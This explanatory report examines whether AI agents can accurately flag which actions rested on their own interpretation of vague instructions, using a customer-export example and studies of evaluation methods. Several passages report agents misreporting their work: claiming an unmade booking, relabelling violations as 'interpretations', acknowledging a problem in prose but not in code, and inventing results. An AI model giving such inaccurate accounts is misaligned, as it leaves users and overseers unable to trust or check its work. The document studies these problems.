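# Can AI agents reliably report which of their actions rested on their own interpretation of the instructions?

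## What the agent is asked to report, and who relies on it

An AI agent is a language model that can answer questions and also carry out tasks, for example by searching files, running programs or sending email. Users seldom specify everything a task requires, so the agent decides the rest itself. When it finishes, it tells the user what it did in a short message. The open question is whether the agent can reliably distinguish, in that message, the actions the user asked for from those that rested on its own interpretation of the request.

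### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, such as open a file, it needs the software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to query a database. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Each request is a tool call. An agent may make a few tool calls or several thousand before it writes a closing message and stops.

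During the run, the harness records the agent's tool calls in an action log, which the agent does not write. Most current models write out their thinking before they answer or act, and researchers call this text written reasoning, or chain of thought. The final report is the agent's closing message to the user.

These texts can contradict each other and the facts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, though the database may hold no reservation. Checking the database quickly settles whether it does. It is harder to check whether an action rested on the agent's own interpretation. A query log may show that the agent selected orders from 1 July onwards, but not whether the user asked for that start date or the agent chose it. To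 find out, someone has to compare the log with the instructions.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, a second model working from a rubric, or a person. If the grader checks only the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, an attempt with a misleading final report scores the same as an equally good attempt with a candid one.

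A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, which lets researchers compare agents. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent reported problems from Python projects and runs each project's tests on the agent's fix. People who build benchmarks usually try to remove ambiguities from the tasks. Anthropic's guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks, which showed that a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Fixing such tasks makes sense for measuring skill, but it means that a well-made benchmark of skill contains few situations in which an agent has an interpretation to report.

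### The customer export

As a running example, suppose a manager writes to an agent, "Export last quarter's active customers to a spreadsheet and send it to the sales team." It is mid-November, and the company's fiscal year starts in February.

| Matter | What the manager plainly instructed | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Last quarter | Calendar quarter (July to September) or fiscal quarter (August to October) |
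| Customers | Active ones only | Everyone who ordered in the quarter, or everyone with an open account |
| Contents | A spreadsheet of customers | Names and email addresses only, or phone numbers and revenue too |
| Delivery | Send it to the sales team | The list for in-house staff, or the wider list that also reaches outside contractors |

Suppose the agent queries orders from July to September, counts every customer with an order as active, adds a revenue column, and emails the file to the wider list, which includes contractors. It then reports that it exported last quarter's active customers and sent the spreadsheet to the sales team. That report is defensible, but the manager still does not know that contractors have her revenue figures, or that the numbers will not match her fiscal-quarter report.

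The agent made an interpretive choice on each of the four open points, which roughly means that it settled the point one way when another permitted way would have made an observable difference. A more useful final report would include a short mark for each choice, saying that the agent used the calendar quarter and not the fiscal one, took "active" to mean having an order in the period, included revenue, and used the wider mailing list. The agent should not mark the fact that it produced a spreadsheet, or that it sent the file instead of just saving it, because the manager told it to do both.

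### Who needs the marks

Marks show a reviewer where to look. With them, the manager can check four lines in a minute instead of reading the log and working out which filters she had asked for.

In longer tasks, the agent makes a large share of the decisions. Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The remaining 80% shows how much a user would have to sift through to find the agent's interpretations unaided. It doesn't measure how often agents interpret their instructions, because many execution decisions are routine and wouldn't need to be marked as interpretations.

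The people who sift through an agent's report remain answerable for the result. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that scientists are still responsible for how a delegated research task is done, so someone who hands off a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that industry guidelines and interface messages urge users to audit and double-check, but the mechanisms for doing so are virtually absent. In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do the same data-science hiring assessment with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to hand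 in invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less in order to break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output.

### Twelve researchers after a long run

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the closest look at this kind of reviewing in *Atlas*. They built a tool for making sense of long agent runs, and began by interviewing 12 researchers and research engineers in fields from language processing to neuroscience. All 12 used coding agents daily or almost daily, and their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. Several spent two hours or more after a run working out what the agent had returned.

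All 12 participants described difficulty in reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. Written plans did not solve this, because they specified the overall task but not which hypotheses to prioritize or how to resolve ambiguities. One participant watched an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another described points where the agent could have made five different decisions and silently picked one: "that was a matter of taste and [agent] doesn't have taste". A third discovered by accident that the agent had hardcoded a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. In a fourth case, one wrong if-statement invalidated a whole experiment, and the researcher caught it only because a domain expert found the result suspicious.

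Some of these are not interpretive choices. The if-statement is a bug, and the sampling limit looks more like a departure from the experiment's design than a way of filling a gap in it. The discarded hypotheses and the silent forks are much closer to interpretive choices. In every case, though, the researchers had the same practical problem, because nothing showed them where to look. The interviews are evidence of how users experience this problem. They don't measure how often agents omit their choices, since nobody compared the agents' final reports with what they had done.

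Suh and colleagues think that asking the agent would only partly help the researcher. Follow-up questions work for someone who already knows what to look for, but after a long run it is hard to know what to ask about. For example, the manager who has forgotten that there are two kinds of quarter will not ask which one the agent used.

The interviews also hint that people would delegate more to an agent that marked its own interpretations well. Every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. One participant, whose agent sometimes laid out its potential decisions in a structured form with reasons, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. That might be well-placed trust or a habit of agreeing with whatever the agent ranks first, and an interview is not enough to determine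 which.

### A coin flip in the agent's instructions

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a randomized trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, used Claude Code to help them evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and ended in a recommendation to roll the programme out or discontinue it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options: measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost; using a levels adjustment or a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares changes over time between groups; including the full membership or only the enrolled farms; and weighting by farm or by production.

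For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, but the participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its side. It had hidden instructions not to falsify data and to change its view if the data were clearly against it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's assigned option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But whoever makes the intermediate choices still has a large influence on the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

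Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, but more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices in writing, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, some nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A director of the cooperative who read those justifications could not tell the analyst's judgment from the agent's. That information would have to come from the agent or from someone reading the log.

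The 86% figure does not represent everyday use, because the researchers had assigned the agent preferences, used a single task with synthetic data, and recruited participants who knew the methods but were new to the subject. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account of the trial, adds that just under a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. However, it also reports a check in which an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents therefore also favor certain options. A preference set by coin flip would spread the influence over both options, but an ordinary agent would push many analysts in the same direction.

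The agent in this trial argued openly for its preferences, and in 77% of the decisions it did so before the analyst had taken a position. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a stance nor asked for alternatives. A mark that reads "used yield per hectare, the standard measure" would probably leave a reviewer just as compliant as these analysts. The mark has to name the alternative, or the reviewer has nothing to weigh. Turner proposes standing rules that make an assistant state such choices and explain why the analyst might decide differently. These rules are easy to try, but whether the agent would then state the right choices still needs testing.

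### What a reliable report needs

To report reliably, the agent must notice when the instructions leave a point open, say so in its report, avoid saying so about points the instructions settle, and accurately describe what it did at each open point. A report can fail on any one of these alone, and the remedies differ, so a tester needs to know which one failed.

An agent that takes "last quarter" to mean July to September, without considering that it could mean a fiscal quarter, doesn't know it has made a choice to report. The omission is sincere, but that doesn't make it less harmful. Another agent may weigh both quarters in its written reasoning, pick one, and then send the manager the same one-sentence report, with no mention of the choice. She can't tell from the report whether the agent missed the ambiguity or noticed it and didn't tell her.

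Selectivity guards against reporting too much. It would be easy to build an agent that marks every choice it made, including making a spreadsheet, sending it, using the calendar quarter and picking a font. Such a report omits nothing, but it gives the manager a long list without showing her which choices deserve her attention. After two or three of these reports, she will stop reading them.

The report also has to match what the agent did. An agent may flag the ambiguity in "last quarter" and say it used the fiscal quarter, when its query actually uses the calendar quarter beginning on 1 July. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a related gap between prose and code when they asked language models to build risk predictors. One task used synthetic records of calls to a child-welfare hotline. Families whose cases the agency had opened received services,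 which may have reduced later reports about them, so a predictor trained on all the records can mistake a child whom the services helped for a child at low risk. When the prompt gave no hint, the five newest models tested acknowledged this problem in their explanations but did nothing about it in their code in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses. The same happened in 60 of 150 healthcare responses and 21 of 150 employment responses. Some of these responses said that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, which was accurate, even though the choice was poor. When a response names the problem without saying this, a reader will easily assume that the code deals with it.

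## Deciding what counts as an interpretive choice

Scoring an agent's marks requires a rule for deciding which actions should be marked. The closest existing rule comes from research on code generation. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studies what language models decide without saying so when they turn a short request into a program. It calls something an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also have satisfied the request while producing meaningfully different code.

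One of Wu's examples is a request for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's solution returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, and returned an empty list when no pair existed. The request didn't specify either behavior, so another programmer could have returned the numbers, or raised an error, and still have done what was asked.

Wu takes "meaningfully different" to mean that the program behaves observably differently on at least one input the request does not rule out. This sensibly excludes things like variable names. It fits less well with another item on Wu's list, the model's use of a hash map (a fast lookup table) instead of comparing every pair. If only one pair is valid, both methods return the same answer and differ only in running time and memory. So either speed is observable behaviour or using a hash map isn't an assumption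 by Wu's definition. For agents, it seems best to count speed and cost when somebody would notice them, as when a query ties up the company database for an hour instead of a second.

### From code to actions

The definition needs a few changes to work for agents. Wu compares the code with the prompt, but an agent usually also has standing rules and a folder of files, any of which may settle what the request leaves open. The agent's choices also show up in what it does and doesn't do. If the customer database contains test accounts and the agent's query doesn't filter them out, the agent has in effect decided that they count as customers.

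The test for an observable difference changes too, because a program may run on thousands of inputs, while an agent sends a particular email once. If the in-house mailing list and the wider one have the same members that day, the choice between them doesn't affect who gets the file. If the agent writes a script that the manager will run every quarter, the evaluator should ask what could happen in later quarters.

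These changes make the rough definition from the customer export stricter. An action now counts as an interpretive choice only if both the instructions and the context leave a point open, and the agent settles it in one permitted way when another permitted way would have made an observable difference. Violations don't count because they aren't permitted.

### Things that look like interpretive choices

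Several other situations are easy to confuse with interpretive choices. They call for different entries in the agent's final report, or none.

| Situation | In the customer export | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Factual ignorance | The manager asks for the last fiscal quarter, and the agent wrongly assumes that the fiscal year starts in January | The start date it assumed, and that it did not check |
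| Trivial implementation detail | The agent runs two database queries where one would have returned the same rows | Nothing |
| False assumption in the request | The company disbanded its sales team in the summer | That the team no longer exists, and what the agent did about it |
| Conflicting instructions | A standing rule forbids sending customer data outside the finance department | Both instructions, and which one it followed |
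| Breaking a clear instruction | The agent exports customers who closed their accounts years ago | That it departed from the request |

In the first case, the manager's wording allows only one correct period, and the agent got it wrong. The original request, which specified only "last quarter", would be ambiguous even to an agent that knew the company's calendar perfectly.

Conflicts between instructions are harder to separate from interpretive choices, because the agent may have to pick which instruction to follow. But whichever it picks, it will break another, so it has no permitted alternative. Sometimes a ranking settles the matter, for example if the developer has told the agent that standing rules override users' requests. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tests a case where the ranking is far from obvious, by putting an instruction in one file of standing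 rules and its opposite in another. A user who learns of a conflict needs to repair the instructions rather than say which reading she prefers.

The most harmful error is to confuse a violation with an interpretive choice, because an agent can easily describe a violation as an interpretation. An agent might report that it "interpreted 'active' broadly to include closed accounts", which looks like a helpful disclosure, but hardly anyone would think the request permitted this. An evaluator who accepts such entries rewards the agent for relabelling its mistakes.

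### Three labels in place of two

Suppose the manager's last six exports in the shared folder all use fiscal quarters, so the agent uses August to October. If the agent can only label its actions "instructed" or "chosen", neither fits. The manager never asked for the fiscal quarter, but "chosen" suggests that the agent could just as well have used the calendar quarter, when almost anyone who had seen the folder would have used the fiscal one. The agent needs a third label, "inferred", and should name the files it relied on.

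The extra label is useful because the manager needs to check each kind of action differently. She can skip the instructed actions. For an inferred action, she should check the evidence. The old exports may have been for the finance department, which works in fiscal quarters, while the sales team doesn't. A chosen action has no evidence to check, so she only has to say what she wants.

Inferences also need their own label because they can be wrong even when the instruction is still valid. In the building-block task of *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), speakers sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks, and the builder has to infer it from context. These inferences are unreliable with a speaker called Literal Lisa, so a good builder should gradually lose confidence in what it infers from her incomplete instructions while staying confident about her complete ones. To do that,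 it has to keep track of which details she gave and which it supplied.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), a study of the standing-rules files that developers write for coding agents, offers a usable criterion for separating what was instructed from what was inferred. It counts an instruction as explicit if the file states it directly and clearly, so that nobody has to infer it from examples or context. An explicit instruction need not come from the user's latest message. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following for coding agents, draws its requirements from system prompts (the developer's standing text), user queries, repository policy files and, optionally, the agent's saved memory. A memory note recording that the manager said "always use fiscal quarters" carries her instruction, but a note recording the agent's own conclusion that she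 seems to prefer them is only evidence of her preference.

The boundary between inferred and chosen is easier to abuse, because an agent can nearly always find some reason for what it did. It helps to count an action as inferred only if the agent can point to something specific it saw during the run that concerns this user or project and would lead most competent readers to the same option. "Most companies report by calendar quarter" doesn't qualify because it is a general default, and an agent that relied on it should say that it chose the default.

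Under the definition, only chosen actions are interpretive choices, because good evidence in the context settles the point. The third label gives evaluators another boundary to disagree about, but with only two labels, they would have to force cases like the fiscal-quarter exports into one or the other.

### Hard cases

Software projects have many unwritten conventions. Suppose every function in a repository signals failure by raising an exception, though no document requires this. An agent that writes its new function the same way has inferred the convention. An agent that returns an error code instead has departed from an evident convention and should report the departure, although the fault is smaller than breaking a written rule. If a third of the existing functions return error codes, the existing code no longer shows which method to use, and an agent that picks either one has made an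 interpretive choice.

Other instructions, such as "include whatever columns the sales team will find useful", leave the decision to the agent. The manager has authorized the agent to pick the columns but hasn't picked them herself, so they are still the agent's choice. Standing rules often leave decisions to the agent too, though less deliberately. Voria and colleagues criticize qualifiers such as "when appropriate" and "if needed" for leaving interpretation to the model, and of the 14,902 candidate instructions they extracted from real files, only 69.3% were explicit. An agent can therefore read all of its standing rules and still have many decisions to make.

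Harder cases concern how far a change should reach. Suppose a shop's software uses one shared function to handle priorities in its returns and warehouse queues, and an agent gets a ticket to add an "expedite" priority after the need came up in returns. If the ticket limits the priority to returns, the agent should make a local change, and if it covers all queues, the agent should change the shared function. Both actions are instructed. If the ticket doesn't specify the scope but the repository's documents show that priorities are meant to be the same everywhere, the agent can infer that the change should be shared. If neither the ticket nor the repository indicates the scope, it is undefined, and an agent that proceeds without asking has made a choice.

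The smaller, local change needs to be marked as an interpretive choice too, even though it seems cautious. If the new priority belongs in every queue, the local change leaves the warehouse without it and adds a special case that someone will have to remove. The project's tests won't show which version was intended, because they check behaviour that somebody has already specified, and both versions could pass all of them.

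### Permission and cause

The phrase "rested on the instructions" has two meanings, and the difference affects what an agent's report can be right or wrong about. PhilPapers' *rule following*, an overview of the philosophical literature, describes a rule as something that can help produce and explain an action, and that an action can accord or conflict with. An instruction licenses an action that accords with it and causes an action that it helped to produce.

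An instruction can license an agent's action without causing it. The manager asks for active customers only, but the agent's usual way of querying the database may drop closed accounts anyway. An instruction can also help cause an action that it doesn't license. The words "sales team" may prompt the agent to add a revenue column, but the manager didn't ask for one, so the column is still an interpretive choice.

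Studies of compliance mostly show only that the instructions permitted an action. Voria and colleagues checked agents' code changes against written instructions and found an average compliance rate of 59.8% per instruction. They acknowledge that they didn't observe what the agents would have done without the instruction, so some of the compliance may come from the models' defaults. Showing that an instruction caused an agent's action requires comparing its behavior under different instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) keeps the input the same and replaces the normal instruction with an unusual one. A model that still gives the normal answer has ignored the instruction and fallen back on its default. The manager could try this by asking for inactive customers. An evaluator can also delete a single clause and measure how the output changes, as *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned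 On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) does to produce a training signal.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a similar problem in people. He contrasts an adult's chess move with that of a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. The adult need not have thought about the rule. The moves differ in their surrounding circumstances, above all in that the adult would cite the rule if challenged. Hart admits that such tests can fail, since a judge may decide on a hunch and then look for a rule that fits. The test is weaker still for a language model, which can easily produce a clause to fit almost anything it has done.

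An agent's marks should therefore show what the instructions licensed. The manager needs this information to review the work, and an evaluator can check it by comparing the action log with the instructions. This also makes the task easier, because an agent can get its marks right by rereading the request and its log as an outsider would, without any insight into its own workings. The causes of the agent's action matter more if the manager wants to know whether different wording would change the next export.

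### Does every instruction need interpretation?

The three labels make sense only if some instructions can simply be followed. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt this in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he raised the paradox that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule. Saul Kripke's more radical version challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. On this view, "send" in the customer export instructions could mean by post, and "spreadsheet" could mean a sheet of paper. Every action would then rest on interpretation, and an agent that marked every action would be right.

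Wittgenstein himself didn't draw that conclusion. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the passage, reads him as attacking the idea that understanding always requires a separate act of interpretation. Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a motor car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never considered the question. Whoever applies the rule has to choose. Further rules about how to interpret rules can't remove all such cases, since they need interpreting too. Hart argues that a case is plain because of "general agreement in judgments" about whether the word applies.

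An evaluator can measure agreement. Kripke's sceptic could fairly object that agreement doesn't show what the manager's words really meant, but the manager only needs to know where another competent person might have acted differently. That doesn't depend on what ultimately makes words meaningful.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score how much readers disagree about a policy. They show readers the policy and a concrete case, and ask whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Answering yes then no counts as 1, no then yes counts as 0, and any other combination counts as 0.5. If *m* is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If 12 of 20 readers say the manager's request permits the calendar quarter and 8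 say it doesn't, the score is 0.96. If 19 of 20 agree that it permits sending the file by email, the score is 0.19. The score is also 1 if every reader is undecided, which is reasonable because the text has then failed to guide any of them.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a related measure, the entropy (roughly, the spread) of reasonable interpreters' judgments about whether an agent's actions comply with a set of rules. Both measures work well for ambiguity, but they can miss underspecification. All 20 readers might agree that the request permits a revenue column and that it also permits leaving revenue out. Neither question would then show any disagreement, even though the request leaves the choice open. An evaluator should also ask readers what they would have done, and count a point as open when they agree that two incompatible actions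 are both allowed.

The choice of readers matters as much as the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* recounts a 1951 British case about a man who fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court disagreed, largely because the law was meant to protect road surfaces. The two courts reached different readings even though everyone involved was competent in English. The readers for the customer export should therefore also know the company and what the file is for. The company's accountants might all read "last quarter" as the fiscal quarter, while a panel of outsiders would disagree with each other.

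Disagreement alone would still produce a mark for the font, because readers would choose many different fonts. The threshold also has to reflect how much the difference matters. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long agent tasks in a controlled way, scores each removable part for criticality and guessability. The font is hard to guess but unimportant. Perhaps nine readers in ten would expect the agent to use the in-house mailing list, but an agent that uses the wider one gives contractors the company's revenue figures. When the stakes are that high, even slight disagreement should be enough for a mark.

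Dong and colleagues warn that their scores are only meaningful for comparisons that use the same cases and readers, so there is no universal cutoff, and a threshold chosen for spreadsheet exports can't be reused for software tickets. Asking a language model how ambiguous an instruction seems is not a reliable shortcut. Such ratings failed on policies that the researchers had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in practice, while asking about concrete cases identified those policies correctly. Simulated readers may make the method cheaper, but so far the researchers have compared them with human readers only on university speech policies. Whether the readers are human or simulated, the evaluator should set the threshold before reading the agent's report, or it will be too easy to decide that whatever the agent left out did not matter.

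## Finding out where the choices really were

To score an agent's marks, an evaluator needs a reference list of the interpretive choices the agent made in that run. The evaluator can't get this list from the action log alone, and asking the agent would be circular because its answers are what the evaluator wants to test.

That leaves the evaluator with four methods, each prone to a different kind of error. She can create a gap in the instructions herself, read the finished work for decisions nobody asked for, run many agents on the same request and see where they differ, or delete part of the request and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

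### Planting a gap

The evaluator plants a gap by taking a complete request, removing or blurring one requirement, and writing down the change. If the original request was to export everyone who ordered between 1 August and 31 October, she might change the dates to "last quarter" and add an entry for the period to the reference list.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, planted gaps in 750 programming problems in three ways:

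- **Missing goal:** they kept the background and deleted the aim of the task.
- **Missing premises:** they deleted a technical constraint, such as the requirement to sort a list in descending order.
- **Ambiguous terminology:** they replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up" or "organize".

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the rewriting and produced 2,250 variants. Three senior software engineers then checked whether the variants would force a solver to assume something and whether a user might plausibly write them. They discarded or rewrote about 12%, so an evaluator who skips this review should expect about one bad variant in eight.

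The missing premises correspond to what this report calls underspecification, and the vague terms to ambiguity. Missing goals are less useful for a reference list, because an agent that has to invent the purpose of a task makes a series of choices, and the evaluator has recorded only one deletion.

The gaps lowered the pass rate. GPT-4o passed the tests on 89.02% of the clarified tasks but only 8.94% of the ambiguous ones, and the rate was lowest, at 6.71%, for tasks with vague terms. But passing or failing doesn't show whether the agent made a choice. The tests accept only the original requirement, so an agent that guesses it correctly passes and one that picks another permitted reading fails, even though both made an interpretive choice and should mark it.

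In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced four kinds of fault into requests to agents that work with operating systems, databases and online services. Only some of these faults leave the agent with a choice to mark.

| Fault | What changes in the request | Does the agent have a choice to mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The user's goal changes or becomes hard to recover | Only if the new wording allows more than one goal |
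| Premise | The request assumes something false | No, but the agent should report the false assumption |
| Parameter | A value is missing, altered or buried in distracting detail | Yes if it is missing, no if the request clearly gives a different value |
| Expression | The wording becomes vague or ambiguous | Yes, if the readings lead to different actions |

An evaluator who assumed that every altered request contained a planted choice would therefore penalize agents for leaving out marks they had no reason to make.

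### Why planted gaps need controls

Bao and colleagues also ran each task with its original instructions. They kept a task only if at least two of three moderately capable models could solve it with complete information. These checks let them attribute failures to the faults rather than to task difficulty. On the operating-system and database tasks, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 91.00 with the original instructions and 46.33 with parameter faults.

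Unaltered tasks are even more important for testing marks. Suppose an agent ends every report with "I assumed you meant the calendar quarter". It will seem perceptive on every task from which the evaluator removed the dates. To catch it, she has to include the unaltered version, which gives the dates and so makes the sentence false. The two versions should otherwise be identical, or she won't know which difference the agent responded to.

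A planted gap may also make no difference. When Bao and colleagues blurred the wording of requests to online services, three of the seven models scored higher than with the original wording. Qwen3's score rose from 68.6 to 75.3. The gains may be due to chance, or the new wording may have suited some of the tasks better, but the blurring didn't hurt these models overall. So the evaluator needs to check that each planted gap can lead to an observable difference.

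She also has to check that the agent can't fill the gap from the context. If she deletes the date range but leaves six fiscal-quarter exports in the shared folder, the agent can infer the range from them and doesn't have to choose one. This risk is greater with operating systems and databases, because the agent can explore them.

Planting gaps takes little human effort, since a model can rewrite tasks in bulk and people only have to review them. Its main weakness is that it misses unintended gaps. The manager's original request had four open points. If the evaluator plants only the one about the period, her list has one entry, and an agent that correctly marks all four points appears to have made three false marks. She can use planted gaps to measure how many known choices an agent catches, but not to tell whether its other marks are wrong.

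### Reading the finished work

A reader can find unintended gaps by comparing the instructions with the finished work and listing every decision the instructions didn't require. Wu built the benchmark for *AssumptionMiner* this way. It has 180 short Python tasks with ambiguous or incomplete prompts. Thirty of the tasks are new, and the other 150 come from the established benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The reference lists contain 676 assumptions, two to five per task.

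GPT-4o drafted all of these lists from the request and the finished code. Its instructions were to list every design decision the request didn't require, with at least one realistic alternative for each. A program then removed duplicates and badly formatted entries. Two developers, one of them an author of the paper, reviewed the 111 assumptions for the 30 new tasks and agreed that 110 were valid. After discussing their disagreements, they corrected the category labels of eight entries and removed two, which left 109.

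Each developer spent about four hours on the review, plus about an hour in a joint meeting. That comes to about 20 minutes of human work per task, for programs that average 11 lines. At that rate, nobody could fully review an agent run with thousands of tool calls.

The developers judged only the assumptions GPT-4o had proposed. This review can remove false entries but doesn't reveal the choices GPT-4o overlooked, so inspection typically produces a list that looks complete but leaves some choices out. Nobody checked the entries for the other 150 tasks, which account for 567 of the 676 assumptions.

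### Matching a choice to the list

Wu then tested how well several models could recover the reference lists from the same prompts and code. This required a rule for deciding when a model's entry matched one on the list.

The lenient rule compares only the category of each choice. Wu uses six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security. For example, if the task is to find two numbers that add up to a target, the reference list might record that the function returns the numbers' positions instead of their values. A model that instead reported using a list rather than another container would still get credit, because both choices concern data format.

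The strict rule also requires the two descriptions to refer to the same decision. A program converts each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning and accepts the pair if the two sets are similar enough. An author labelled 30 pairs by hand to choose the cutoff. The best cutoff matched those labels on only 24 of the 30 pairs, so the strict scores are rough too.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

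| Method | Same category | Same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the code's comments | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek and the larger Qwen combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o's scores aren't comparable with the others because the test asked it to reproduce lists it had drafted with the same prompt. Among the other models, the best score falls from 0.816 to 0.662 when the model has to identify the actual decision. The lower score is the relevant one for the manager, because learning that the agent made some choice about delivery doesn't help her much if she can't tell that the choice was to include the contractors.

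The models missed some choices and reported others that were not in the code. They missed a choice to keep user accounts only in memory, because it appeared in the code only as an empty dictionary. They also reported that login tokens expired after an hour, when the code set no such limit. Decisions about storage and security were among the hardest to identify, but the benchmark contains only 13 of them, so the estimates for those categories are imprecise.

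The wording of the question made a large difference. On the 30 new tasks, asking a model directly to list assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41. Asking which clarifying questions it would have put to the user gave 0.37, because the model produced hypothetical questions instead of identifying what the code did. Asking it to reason first gave 0.56, and the structured prompt that asks for alternatives gave 0.59. The last two scores are too close to separate on 30 tasks, but it is clear that an evaluator should ask what choices the model made in the finished work rather than what was unclear in the request.

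She should also combine several readers. Keeping every entry that either DeepSeek or the larger Qwen model found gave a recall of 0.857 and a precision of 0.755 under the lenient rule. Keeping only the entries both found raised precision to 0.887 but cut recall to 0.624. The longer list is better for a first draft, since a person can delete a false entry much faster than she can find a missing one.

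### Whose code did the models read?

In Wu's test of AssumptionMiner, every model received the same stored prompts and programs, so the Qwen and DeepSeek models were reading code that another model had written. The intended design seems closer to self-report, because a model is meant to produce code together with a list of its own assumptions. Wu doesn't name the model that wrote the programs. It may have been GPT-4o, since the new tasks were designed to be short enough for GPT-4o to solve, but even then GPT-4o later received the programs as text, like the other models.

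The scores therefore measure how well a model can read someone else's work. An agent could use the same skill on its own log and files, so correct marks are no evidence that it has special access to its own decisions. To show that it does, a researcher would have to compare the agent with an outside model that sees the same material.

The test was also much easier than the task agents normally face. The models read one short program and were asked directly for design decisions. An agent at the end of a long run has to find its choices among many routine steps, usually without being asked. Wu's figures don't measure how well it would do that.

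### Running many agents on one request

A reader may miss a choice because no alternative comes to mind. The evaluator can give many agents the same request and materials and compare what they did, so the reader doesn't have to imagine alternatives that other agents took.

Social scientists first tried this with people. In one study, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using that dataset and two others. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity each agent had to estimate, then ran 4,946 analyses with four models.

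The agents still reached conflicting conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, even the valid analyses differed on the direction of the effect. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to specific choices, including how many other factors to adjust for, which regression method to use, and whether to pool survey years. An evaluator wants these choices on a reference list.

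An evaluator has to remove flawed analyses before comparing runs, though, or her list will include mistakes as well as choices. A second AI model reviewed each analysis and rejected about a third of them, for problems such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The researchers had told some agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, and more than half of those agents' analyses failed the review, compared with 21% to 23% for agents with the other prompts.

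In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent try 100 statistical models over ten rounds and log every one with its reasons. For the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, 4,392 of the logged models passed review. Each run cost about $1.68, and the whole question cost about $100.

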